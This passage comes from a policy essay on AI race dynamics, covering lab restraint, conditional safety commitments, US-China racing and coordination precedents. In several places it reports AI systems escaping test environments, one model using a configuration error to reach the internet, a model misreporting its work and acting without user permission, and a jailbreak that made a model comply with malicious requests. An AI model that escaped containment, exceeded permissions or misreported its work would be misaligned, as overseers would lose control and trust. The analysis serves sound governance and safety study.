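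Public documents confirm parts of this account. METR, one of the outside testers, wrote that it had examined OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time and with limited access. In the same month, OpenAI published a new version of its safety policy, which says it may relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to remain more protective than that rival. Under this policy, OpenAI's level of care depends partly on what its competitors do, as it did for players in the AI-race game who responded to their rival's last move. The clause alone does not show that OpenAI has relaxed its requirements.

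Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation about three weeks later. The documentation came late, but Google may have finished its safety tests before the release.

The claim that competition made OpenAI test less carefully therefore remains unproven. There is better evidence that testing time fell, but this is weak evidence of less care, since a few days of automated tests may cover more than weeks of work by hand. The biologists in Hill and Stein's survey planned to cut their time by a third and their checks by much less. Testing can also be dangerous, as when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026. A proper study would compare similar models that developers released with and without a close rival, measuring both how long the tests took and how many serious faults they missed.

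## When one company slows down alone

A company can take more time for safety work on its own, but much of the benefit depends on how its rivals respond. Gan calculated the response by fixing the share of computing power that one of the three companies in the takeoff model puts into capability research and letting the other two choose their shares freely. If nobody holds back, each company puts 50 percent of its computing power into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe is 75 percent.

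| Capability research at the restrained company | Capability research at each rival | Probability of catastrophe if one company holds back | Probability if all three hold back equally | Share of the full reduction that one company achieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

At 0.06 percent, the restrained company has almost stopped. The two rivals still create most of the danger, so if they carried on as before, the probability would fall only to about 61 percent. It falls another four percentage points because the rivals slow down too.

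Gan's formulas also imply that a company that almost stops finishes the takeoff about four years after its rivals, and that its chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about one in a hundred. Its expected value falls by about a fifth, although its business is more likely to survive. Each rival's expected value more than doubles, because a catastrophe is less likely and a competitor has nearly dropped out.

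A company loses far less from milder restraint. If it cuts its research share to 10 percent, its expected value falls by only about 1 percent, because the extra safety almost makes up for its lower chance of winning the prize. Each rival gains about 40 percent. The company's small loss depends on the assumption that full speed is very dangerous. If it is not, the company gives up much of its chance of the prize for very little extra safety.

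Rivals do not always slow down in response. When one company holds back a little, the others become more likely to win, which has two opposite effects. They have more to lose in a catastrophe, so they have a reason to be more careful. But in a field of three or more, each rival's chance of winning also moves closer to one half, where a month's head start makes the most difference, so speed becomes more tempting. Gan finds that rivals slow down if

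Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if the left side is smaller. Here Π is the prize, B is the business that each surviving company keeps and N is the number of companies. With two companies the right side is zero, so the rival always slows down, as it did in the two-firm patent race. With three companies the prize must be worth more than 3 times the business, with four more than 8 times, and with five more than 15 times. One company's restraint is therefore most likely to spur its rivals on in a crowded field. In Gan's baseline the ratio is exactly 3, so rivals ignore a small act of restraint and respond only to a large one.

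The model leaves out other ways one company affects the rest. Rivals that copy a leader have less to copy when it slows down, and employees and customers may reward a company for being careful.

### Companies that held back

Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before any company had released a popular chatbot. It kept testing the model and did not release it until March 2023, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT in November 2022. OpenAI gained most from Anthropic's voluntary delay, since it became the best-known AI company.

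Nobody can calculate what the delay cost, because nobody knows how well a chatbot from a small, little-known company would have sold. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes in general terms that Anthropic has at many points "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's in 2026, so the loss was not permanent.

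OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. According to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and barred internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after a pause that Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts at 11 days.

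During the pause, OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. But *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that it was less honest about what it had and had not done, and would continue without asking the user for permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told reporters that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

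OpenAI took both steps without a regulator's order, but it had little choice about the pause because it had just failed to contain the kind of model it was training. Cancelling the release was closer to voluntary restraint, although OpenAI would also have risked losing customers by releasing an agent that misreported its work.

Rivals gained some ground in the meantime. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* gives October scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents: 66.4 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 65.7 percent for Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 58.2 percent for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's earlier model. By mid-November OpenAI had recovered, and GPT-6.2 Astra was one of the top two models. OpenAI's flat revenue that autumn was probably due more to customers' disappointment with that model than to an 11-day pause.

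Anthropic's restraint in November 2026 was much closer to a free choice. It delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that Amodei called the decision proactive and said no security incident had prompted it. Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Safety and security staff may use it immediately.

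Two further steps could matter as much as the six-week delay. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from teams that develop frontier capabilities to work such as alignment. According to Parekh, they include several of its most senior capability researchers, so the move could slow the company for longer than six weeks. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. It is still selling its existing models and continuing its research, so these steps slow its work without stopping it.

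Anthropic took these steps while its model was at the top of the rankings and it had a lead it could give up. Its shares rose by about 8 percent in early trading on the day of the announcement, which suggests investors did not expect a heavy loss, though one morning's trading is weak evidence. In early December it was too soon to tell whether rivals would benefit. On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay that proposed limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. Their proposal could lead to a common rule, but it does not by itself slow OpenAI down.

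Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had faced a comparable interruption a few months earlier, when it had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls. Its revenue still stayed well ahead of OpenAI's that summer, but OpenAI could not take full advantage of the suspension because US officials had also made it delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

Moonshot held back one ability instead of slowing its research. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on Moonshot's own hacking test, the older Kimi K3 solved 33.3 percent of tasks, the released K3.1 Pro solved 81 percent, and a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5 percent. Moonshot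 therefore gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement on that test.

Moonshot made the cut voluntarily, but it had reasons to look careful. Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment in August, and the White House had accused the company of using banned chips. Despite the cut, Moonshot still had the best open-weight model, K3.1 Pro, in early December. However, DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1-Flash scored 85.7 percent on the same hacking test. Criminals can download that model for free and use it for cyberattacks instead, so the cut probably made the public only slightly safer.

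A frontier developer can evidently recover from a delay of days or weeks. Anthropic also recovered from a delay of several months in 2022, when the market was young, but no frontier developer has tried stopping for a year.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to limit the competitive disadvantage of restraint by making parts of their safety policies depend on what competitors do. OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, lets it relax its requirements if a rival is less careful. OpenAI said it would first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It would also announce the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the rival.

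The clause soon drew criticism (Fortune, 2025). One problem is that the least careful frontier developer can lower the standard for everyone. If one company tests a model for two weeks and most others test for eight, the others could cut their testing to three weeks and still be more protective than that company.

The condition about overall risk makes more sense for some dangers, such as weapons, than for loss of control. If a rival has already released a model that helps people build a weapon, a second model with the same ability may add little risk. But a rival's badly controlled system does not make OpenAI's own any safer, and in Gan's model each company's research is a separate source of danger. OpenAI also judges for itself whether it has met the conditions.

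The February 2026 revision of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* includes an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, discusses the reasoning behind the revision. The reasoning is that if Anthropic slowed down to put safeguards in place and others did not, it would fall behind and less responsible companies could take the lead. Anthropic would then lose what the policy calls its "ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit". This is premise 3 of the argument for speed, with other companies in place of China.

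GovAI's second reason is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because a declaration could oblige the company to adopt very costly safeguards or even pause. That incentive could have given outsiders a misleading picture of the risk.

Under the new policy, Anthropic promises to delay development and release as needed if it is ahead. The delay ends when it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or when it has used up its lead. Anthropic would therefore lose no more than its lead by delaying, and leads among American companies are often only weeks long. But it would return to full speed just as a rival caught up, which is when patent-race models predict the hardest racing.

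Conditional promises can also encourage care. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace because each knows that if it raced, the other would too. But OpenAI's clause covers only what happens when a rival is less careful. If OpenAI also promised to tighten its safeguards whenever its rivals tightened theirs, those rivals would have a reason to go first.

### Whether good practice spreads

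Amodei believes that a careful company can show that responsible practices are possible and use market forces to make other companies adopt them. He calls this a "Race to the Top", which is different from building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His main example is hiring. When candidates accept a job at Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few do, he writes, "other companies become much more interested" in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, and rivals can adopt any safety technique that Anthropic publishes.

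In 2026, Anthropic committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps to the whole industry. This fits the account, but the government backed the accord, so it is unclear whether hiring or customers played any part. Otherwise Amodei relies on his own experience, which nobody outside the companies can easily check.

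Competitors are probably less likely to copy a slowdown than other practices. A company can adopt a testing method or admit an outside evaluator without losing much speed. Copying a slowdown means giving up much more speed, and a company that refuses may win customers from the slower one. Pressure from staff and customers would outweigh that incentive only if they cared a great deal about the pace of research.

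Amodei also concedes that there is "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company sets a more powerful example, but being ahead also speeds up the field. This tension is the main objection in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). He argues that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also lead a race to the top on safety, and that its example induces others to join both races. Whether that is a good trade depends on how safe the resulting standard is, and he considers Anthropic's "woefully inadequate".

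Amodei accepts that a company in second place can still set an example, though with less force, so Mowshowitz sees less need for Anthropic to lead. He likes the effect on hiring but worries that it could mislead other companies about what attracts staff. Candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice because they think they should.

Neither of them measures how strong these effects are. One could compare how quickly rivals adopt Anthropic's safety practices with how quickly they match its models. Rivals have usually matched its models within months, so the safety practices would have to spread at least that fast to keep up.

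### What 14 days would buy

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait far too short. He supposes that Anthropic can no longer stop its AI from taking control of the world six generations of Claude after recursive self-improvement takes off. Waiting 14 days for each generation would gain 84 days in total.

Even this estimate overstates how much the waits slow Anthropic, because it assumes that all progress stops during each one. Anthropic can keep using its older models for capability research during those two weeks. If an older model supports research at 80 percent of the new one's speed, Anthropic loses less than three days of progress per wait, or about 17 days over six waits.

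Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step" and wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. In Gan's model, as a rough estimate, a delay of 84 days (14 for each of six generations) would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent if all three companies waited, and to about 73 percent if only one did. In the same model, a 12-month delay by all three would lower the probability to 47 percent.

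Häggström's deeper complaint is that Anthropic will adopt the longer wait only if its competitors do the same. He thinks it obvious that anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, unconditionally. This view is called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander has argued against it, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, have criticised Alexander's argument. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, but he does not believe that.

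Gan's figures partly support Häggström. A company that almost stopped would lower the probability of catastrophe by 18 percentage points and give up about a fifth of its own expected value. Most people outside the company would probably accept that trade. Amodei has grounds to reject the calculation, because Gan treats the three companies as equally dangerous, whereas Amodei founded Anthropic on the belief that the industry would be more dangerous without it.

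## Whether it matters who is ahead

Premise 3, that a rival's victory would be worse than one's own hurried victory, has two versions. In the first, a careful company should lead so that a careless one does not. Amodei's belief that the industry would be more dangerous without Anthropic is an example. In the second, democracies should lead so that authoritarian states do not.

The first version is based on the fear that a careless rival will lose control of the AI it builds. If the rival is an authoritarian state, people also fear what it would do with a system that worked as intended.

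Aschenbrenner expressed the second fear most starkly in 2024. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes his prediction that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. He wrote that in the race to build it, "the free world's very survival will be at stake". Amodei's essay of September 2026 expresses both fears. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his warning that Chinese projects would run risks of misalignment that American companies are careful to prevent. Even if the Chinese projects avoided those risks, Amodei adds, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for instance with AI-driven drones.

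Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case that it matters who is ahead. It argues that authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could remove that need. Anthropic also expects that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without proper testing. It therefore wants the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, although most estimates put the current lead at well under a year.

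American officials put the claim more briefly. Qi reports that in September 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI companies should be accountable for what they create but the country had to stay ahead of China. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's version, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which assumes premise 3 without giving a reason for it.

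### How bad a rival's victory would have to be

A simple rule makes the premise easier to test. Count one's own safe win as 1, a catastrophe as 0 and a rival's safe win as v. If p is the risk of catastrophe and w is one's chance of winning, the expected value of a policy is

(1 − p) × [w + (1 − w)v]

Racing is the better policy only if this number is larger for racing than for slowing down. In the following example with invented numbers, racing raises the chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7 but doubles the risk.

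| | Risk of catastrophe | Chance of winning | Value if v = 0.5 | Value if v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 20% | 0.7 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Slowing | 10% | 0.4 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Racing and not racing are equally good when v is about 0.67. Someone with that v thinks a rival's certain safe win is as good as a gamble with a two-in-three chance of winning safely themselves and a one-in-three chance of catastrophe. Racing therefore makes sense here only for people who would accept more than a one-in-three chance of catastrophe to try to win in the rival's place.

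Some people would refuse that gamble whoever the rival was. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". That view puts v close to 1 even for a Nazi victory.

A government that cares only about its own survival may put v at 0. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it does not. If Chinese dominance is as bad as extinction, the United States should build, because 10 percent is less than 20. But the United States would do better to hold back if it valued a safe Chinese win at more than about 0.56, assuming that a Chinese system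 would also have a 10 percent chance of escaping control and that a world without superintelligence is as good as an American win.

The other numbers matter as much as v. If slowing down lowered the chance of winning only from 0.7 to 0.6, the break-even value of v in the first example would be 0.17, and racing would make sense only for someone who thought a rival's win almost as bad as a catastrophe. If slowing down instead reduced the risk only from 20 to 18 percent, the break-even value would be 0.92, and almost anyone who preferred to win should race. A country with a large lead can therefore easily justify a mild slowdown, provided it uses the time to make AI safer.

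### When the risk depends on who wins

The rule has so far assumed that the risk is the same whoever wins, so a country that slows down halves the danger even if its rival wins. A careless rival would not become careful so conveniently. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a model in which the risk depends on the winner's own precautions. If q is the risk when the rival wins, the value of a policy becomes

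w(1 − p) + (1 − w)(1 − q)v

The next table keeps the other numbers from the example and changes only the rival's risk.

| Rival's risk if one races | Rival's risk if one slows down | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.67 |
| 20% | 20% | 0.83 |
| 30% | 30% | 0.95 |
| 30% | 15% | 0.67 |

The case for speed is strongest when the rival is careless and never changes its behaviour. In the third row, even someone who thinks a safe Chinese win is nearly as good as an American one should race. In the last row, the rival starts out just as careless but takes more care once it is no longer under pressure, and the balance between racing and slowing down returns to where it began.

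When the same formula is applied to companies, v is close to 1 if the public hardly minds which American company builds a safe system. A careful company with these numbers then lowers the overall risk by racing only if its rival's win would carry a risk above 33 percent, compared with 20 percent for its own hurried win. The company therefore has to be much safer than its rival, and its leaders are poor judges of whether it is. If three companies each believe that they are the careful one, all three will race even though at least two of them are wrong.

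Anthropic offers some evidence that Chinese developers are less careful than American ones. In 2025 only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. Chinese developers also often release open-weight models, and anyone can remove the safeguards from these.

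These figures mostly concern misuse by customers, though, and are weak evidence of whether a developer would lose control of its own system. The American record on loss of control is not obviously better. The most serious known escape of 2026 involved an OpenAI system, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment a few weeks later.

Roussel and colleagues also work out when two states would choose to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and may still win, while a winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and there is moderate uncertainty about the technology. Converted to the scale used here, their formulas imply that each state will keep to a joint pause if v is above 0.43, but will pause alone only if v is above 0.68.

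A lead changes this. If one state would win 80 percent of the time when both behaved alike, it would pause alone at any v above 0.21, but the follower would join it only at a v above 0.64. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races to overtake it. The long American lead that Anthropic wants would therefore make American restraint more likely and Chinese restraint less likely.

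### Whether the winner would control what it built

Katzke and Futerman accept the racers' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that the same belief makes racing dangerous. If China thought an American project was about to make its nuclear deterrent useless, it would have a reason to attack the project's data centres before the work was finished. A system able to overwhelm every army would also be the most dangerous kind to lose control of. It would probably have to improve very fast to gain such an advantage before others caught up, leaving little time to develop ways to control it.

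This means that v and p are connected in the decision rule. People who put v near 0 because the winner will dominate the world should also expect racing to be especially risky, so they cannot combine the lowest v with a modest p. But Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control would be, and someone who thinks it very unlikely can accept their reasoning and still want to race.

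They add that even a controlled superintelligence could end democracy in the country that built it, because the few people in charge of it could overpower everyone else. One's own safe win would then be worth less than 1. If it were worth 0.8, the balance in the first example would tip at a v of 0.53 instead of 0.67. Amodei also takes this danger seriously. In a January essay quoted in Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he ranked AI companies themselves as the next risk after authoritarian governments.

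Bauschard accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by describing AI as hard to control when he writes about safety but as an obedient weapon when he writes about China. The charge is a little unfair, since Amodei's warning covers both a Chinese system that escapes control and one that does not. Bauschard is more persuasive when he asks what China would be leading in. A better model is not enough to produce drones, which also take minerals, factories, energy and trained soldiers, so a country could be ahead in models without being able to dominate anyone.

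Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise doubt that being one step ahead in capability would be enough to dominate. The leader might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models or sabotaging its data centres. If AI has no finish line, as Anthropic also believes, a rival's temporary lead would be much less terrible than Aschenbrenner suggests.

### Whether racing makes the rival race

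Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign points to the outcomes of racing and restraint. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, because a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But under this scoring it also loses nothing by doing so, and if the rival races, it does better by racing too.

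Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's case therefore also depends on the claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. With these points, holding back is the better choice if it lowers the chance that the rival races by more than a third. That fraction is only illustrative, because the points are meant only to rank the outcomes. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless, but they consider such certainty unrealistic.

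Some evidence suggests that American talk of winning has provoked people in China. Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match his skills within a year. Liu wrote that he had "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and that he especially did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. But Liu is only one engineer, and part of his reasoning is that other companies would make his skills obsolete anyway. That part is premise 4 from a Chinese employee's perspective, and it would apply even if nobody in Washington mentioned China.

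A hostile tone may also reduce domestic support for cooperation. A 2026 reader's letter in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study did not cover political leaders, who would decide whether to cooperate.

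Anthropic replies that a large American lead would make China more willing to discuss safety and would relieve the pressure on both sides. The patent-race models support the second point, since rivals in them work hardest when they are level. But a follower in those models can only work harder or give up, whereas a state can use force. Even if Americans regard their lead as a safety margin, China could see it as its last chance to act. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics that warned China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Rendall and colleagues add that AI is much harder to count than missiles, so each side may misjudge how far ahead the other is.

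### Dropping safety rules to stay ahead

People often use Premise 3 to argue against regulation as well as against slowing down. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should give up safety rules now to gain a lead that will protect it later. Abiri rejects all three assumptions this belief depends on: that the lead will last, that the rules slow companies down, and that the lead adds more to security than dropping the rules takes away.

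Abiri disputes the first by noting that the gap in performance between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in thirteen months. The evidence against the second is weaker. In a trial of a risk-management framework by NIST, the American standards institute, 67 percent of participants said it had streamlined their work. Financial technology companies in a regulatory sandbox, where they could test products under supervision, attracted about 15 percent more funding. Neither example is much evidence about a rule meant to limit the pace of AI research, because such a rule would have to slow companies to work.

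The argument about security is the strongest of the three. A lead over China does not stop criminals from using American models for cyberattacks, or small groups from using them to make biological weapons, but required tests and safeguards might. A country that dropped those requirements to beat one rival would be more exposed to everyone else. This is an objection to careless speed, however, and a supporter of racing could accept strict rules against misuse while opposing any limit on how fast capabilities improve.

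### How Chinese critics read the calls to slow down

Chinese state media were hostile to Amodei's proposal from the start. Two days after his essay appeared, the People's Daily article *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quoted an expert who called his remarks about China "hostile" and "groundless". At a press conference the same day, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global AI governance.

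The most detailed criticism is in Global Times' *US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown actually pose real risks* (2026). Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology research institute in Beijing, told the newspaper that the leaders wanted to turn short-term leads into "lasting institutional barriers". Sacks had already made the same charge of regulatory capture. The newspaper also pointed out that Amodei published his essay the day after news broke of Anthropic's plan to raise $100 billion from investors, and that the company was still buying huge amounts of computing power.

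The state-run *Global Times* has a clear interest in the dispute, but part of its criticism is sound. Amodei asked for slower development along with tighter controls on chip exports to China and stronger action against distillation. To the Chinese government, that looks like a request to accept second place permanently, which would give it reason to doubt the talk of shared safety.

Other parts have proved less accurate. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told Qi that "No company will actually slow down", but two months later Anthropic delayed training its next model. Critics in the West, such as Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, have attacked the plan for the opposite reason. Each side stresses the part of the plan it dislikes, since pacing would use up some of the American lead while export controls would protect it.

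### Whether China is racing for the same goal

The case for racing is much weaker if the rival is not trying to build superintelligence first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found in 2025 that neither China's public statements nor the evidence on its investment showed it was racing to AGI. They add that governments were spending relatively little on the most advanced systems, and that researchers still moved between countries. In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues still judged that China did not appear "bent on racing to superintelligence".

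Some Chinese companies seem to be pursuing superintelligence. Roussel and colleagues note that in 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Anthropic points out that the Chinese government has put tens of billions of dollars into AI and chips, and that its army uses DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. But military use of existing AI doesn't show that the government is racing to build superintelligence, and its AI+ programme aims mainly to spread AI through the economy.

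The evidence is consistent with Chinese companies wanting to reach the frontier and their government caring more about using AI widely. If so, the United States could slow down without losing much of its chance of staying ahead, as in the example with a threshold of 0.17. But the Chinese government could change its priorities, and each time an American president says that whoever wins AI wins everything, it has more reason to do so.

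## Agreements to slow down together

The fourth premise of the argument for speed is that nobody can bind the rivals to slow down too. Congress could set one limit for all American companies but has not done so. For the United States and China to slow down together, each would have to check that the other was complying.

### What an agreement needs

Rivals who agree to slow down need a limit they can measure, a way to check that everyone keeps to it, and either a penalty for breaking it or some benefit that a cheat would lose. A ceiling on the computing power used in one training run is measurable, though it loosens as better methods get more out of the same chips. The rule in Gan's model, a limit on the share of computing power that goes to capability research, would be harder to check because a company can quickly switch chips from serving customers to research.

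In that model, a promise alone does not keep companies at a slower pace. Competition for the prize and the hazard externality still push each company to hurry, so Gan concludes that each would gain by going faster than the pace they would choose together.

The two-firm patent race shows roughly how large a penalty must be. A firm that keeps the agreement expects 0.36 of the prize, and one that secretly breaks it expects 0.43. If inspectors catch half of all breaches, the fine has to be about 0.14 of the prize to cancel the gain of 0.07. But if the other firm notices immediately and returns to full speed, the cheat expects only 0.30, less than if it had kept the agreement. Fast detection can therefore replace a fine, provided the other firm can still catch up.

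### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists managed a voluntary pause in 1974 and 1975. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, had shown with their colleagues how to join DNA from different sources and copy it inside bacteria. Other scientists worried that someone might accidentally create a dangerous microbe.

In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer both signed, although they had as much to gain from recombinant DNA as anyone.

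The pause lasted about seven months, until a conference at Asilomar in California in February 1975. The participants replaced it with rules that required stronger containment for riskier experiments and still prohibited a few of the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these rules into guidelines for the laboratories it funded in June 1976.

Researchers generally kept to the moratorium, though it had no inspectors and no legal force. The letter described the experiments precisely enough for any biologist to recognise them. The field was small, and most of its money came from public bodies that could withdraw their funding. Scientists also had little to gain from secret experiments, because they were rewarded for publishing. The moratorium was short, and everyone knew a conference would review it.

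Little money was at stake during the seven-month moratorium, though a lot was in the long run. Boyer co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies built on the method, only in 1976, and its human insulin did not reach patients until 1982. Stanford filed for a patent on the Cohen-Boyer method in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. The scientists had published their results a year earlier, and the legal deadline for filing was days away. The filing did not break the moratorium, which covered experiments. The patent later earned Stanford and the University of California about $255 million.

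The patent protected the universities' claim while research was paused, which makes the precedent less encouraging for AI. An AI developer relies instead on lead time and secrecy, both of which can erode during a pause. It can also profit from a discovery without publishing it, so its rivals may never learn that it broke the agreement.

Compliance with the NIH's safety guidelines weakened once a commercial race began. In 1977 a San Francisco team trying to clone the insulin gene used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved version. The guidelines did not bind private companies, but Stanford's patent partly made up for this, because the NIH let Stanford license the method on condition that licensees followed the safety rules.

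### The White House accord

The present American agreement has checks but no limit on speed. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its other title, "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each company promises four layers of control:

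- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cybersecurity and biological threats
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The accord sets no penalties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Earlier that day, he had promised never to stifle AI's growth.

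Gan finds that the accord would not slow the race, because each company would still choose its own speed and gain as much as before by going faster. The audits could make companies do more safety work, but companies would respond by speeding up, which would cancel part of the benefit. If every company doubled the share of its computing power spent on safety from 5 to 10 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent, while the share spent on capability research would rise from 50 to 59 percent. If audits instead made safety research 25 percent more productive, the probability would fall to 63 percent if companies kept the same speed, but only to 66 percent after they sped up in response.

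A reduction of 9 percentage points would still be large for an agreement that burdens its signers so little. But Gan's model cannot show whether these audits would achieve it, because it does not include how well auditors do their work.

Audits could also help make a limit on the speed of AI development possible, since such a limit is harder to sustain when companies hide their progress. But the accord does not require companies to publish their auditors' findings, so for now it does little to reassure rivals.

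### Amodei's plan and his proposed law

Amodei's plan of September 2026 has three steps. First, frontier developers give outside evaluators access like that of employees. Democratic governments and industry then work together to govern the pace of AI. Finally, the United States seeks coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November Amodei added five principles for American legislation:

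1. Developers must assess the risks of their models.
2. They must test the models and submit to audits.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside the companies.
4. Speed limits must prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. The law must provide for pacing the frontier.

He still considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

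The third principle responds to a weakness in the voluntary version, which is that a company that chooses to admit evaluators can also send them away. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors, Amodei's precedent for embedded evaluators, are inside banks only because the government requires it. Karpf adds that AI companies pay so well that evaluators would either want to work for them or be outmatched by their staff. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's books before Enron collapsed. A law could stop companies from dismissing their evaluators, but it would also have to deal with pay and job offers. For example, a public agency could employ the evaluators and charge the companies for them.

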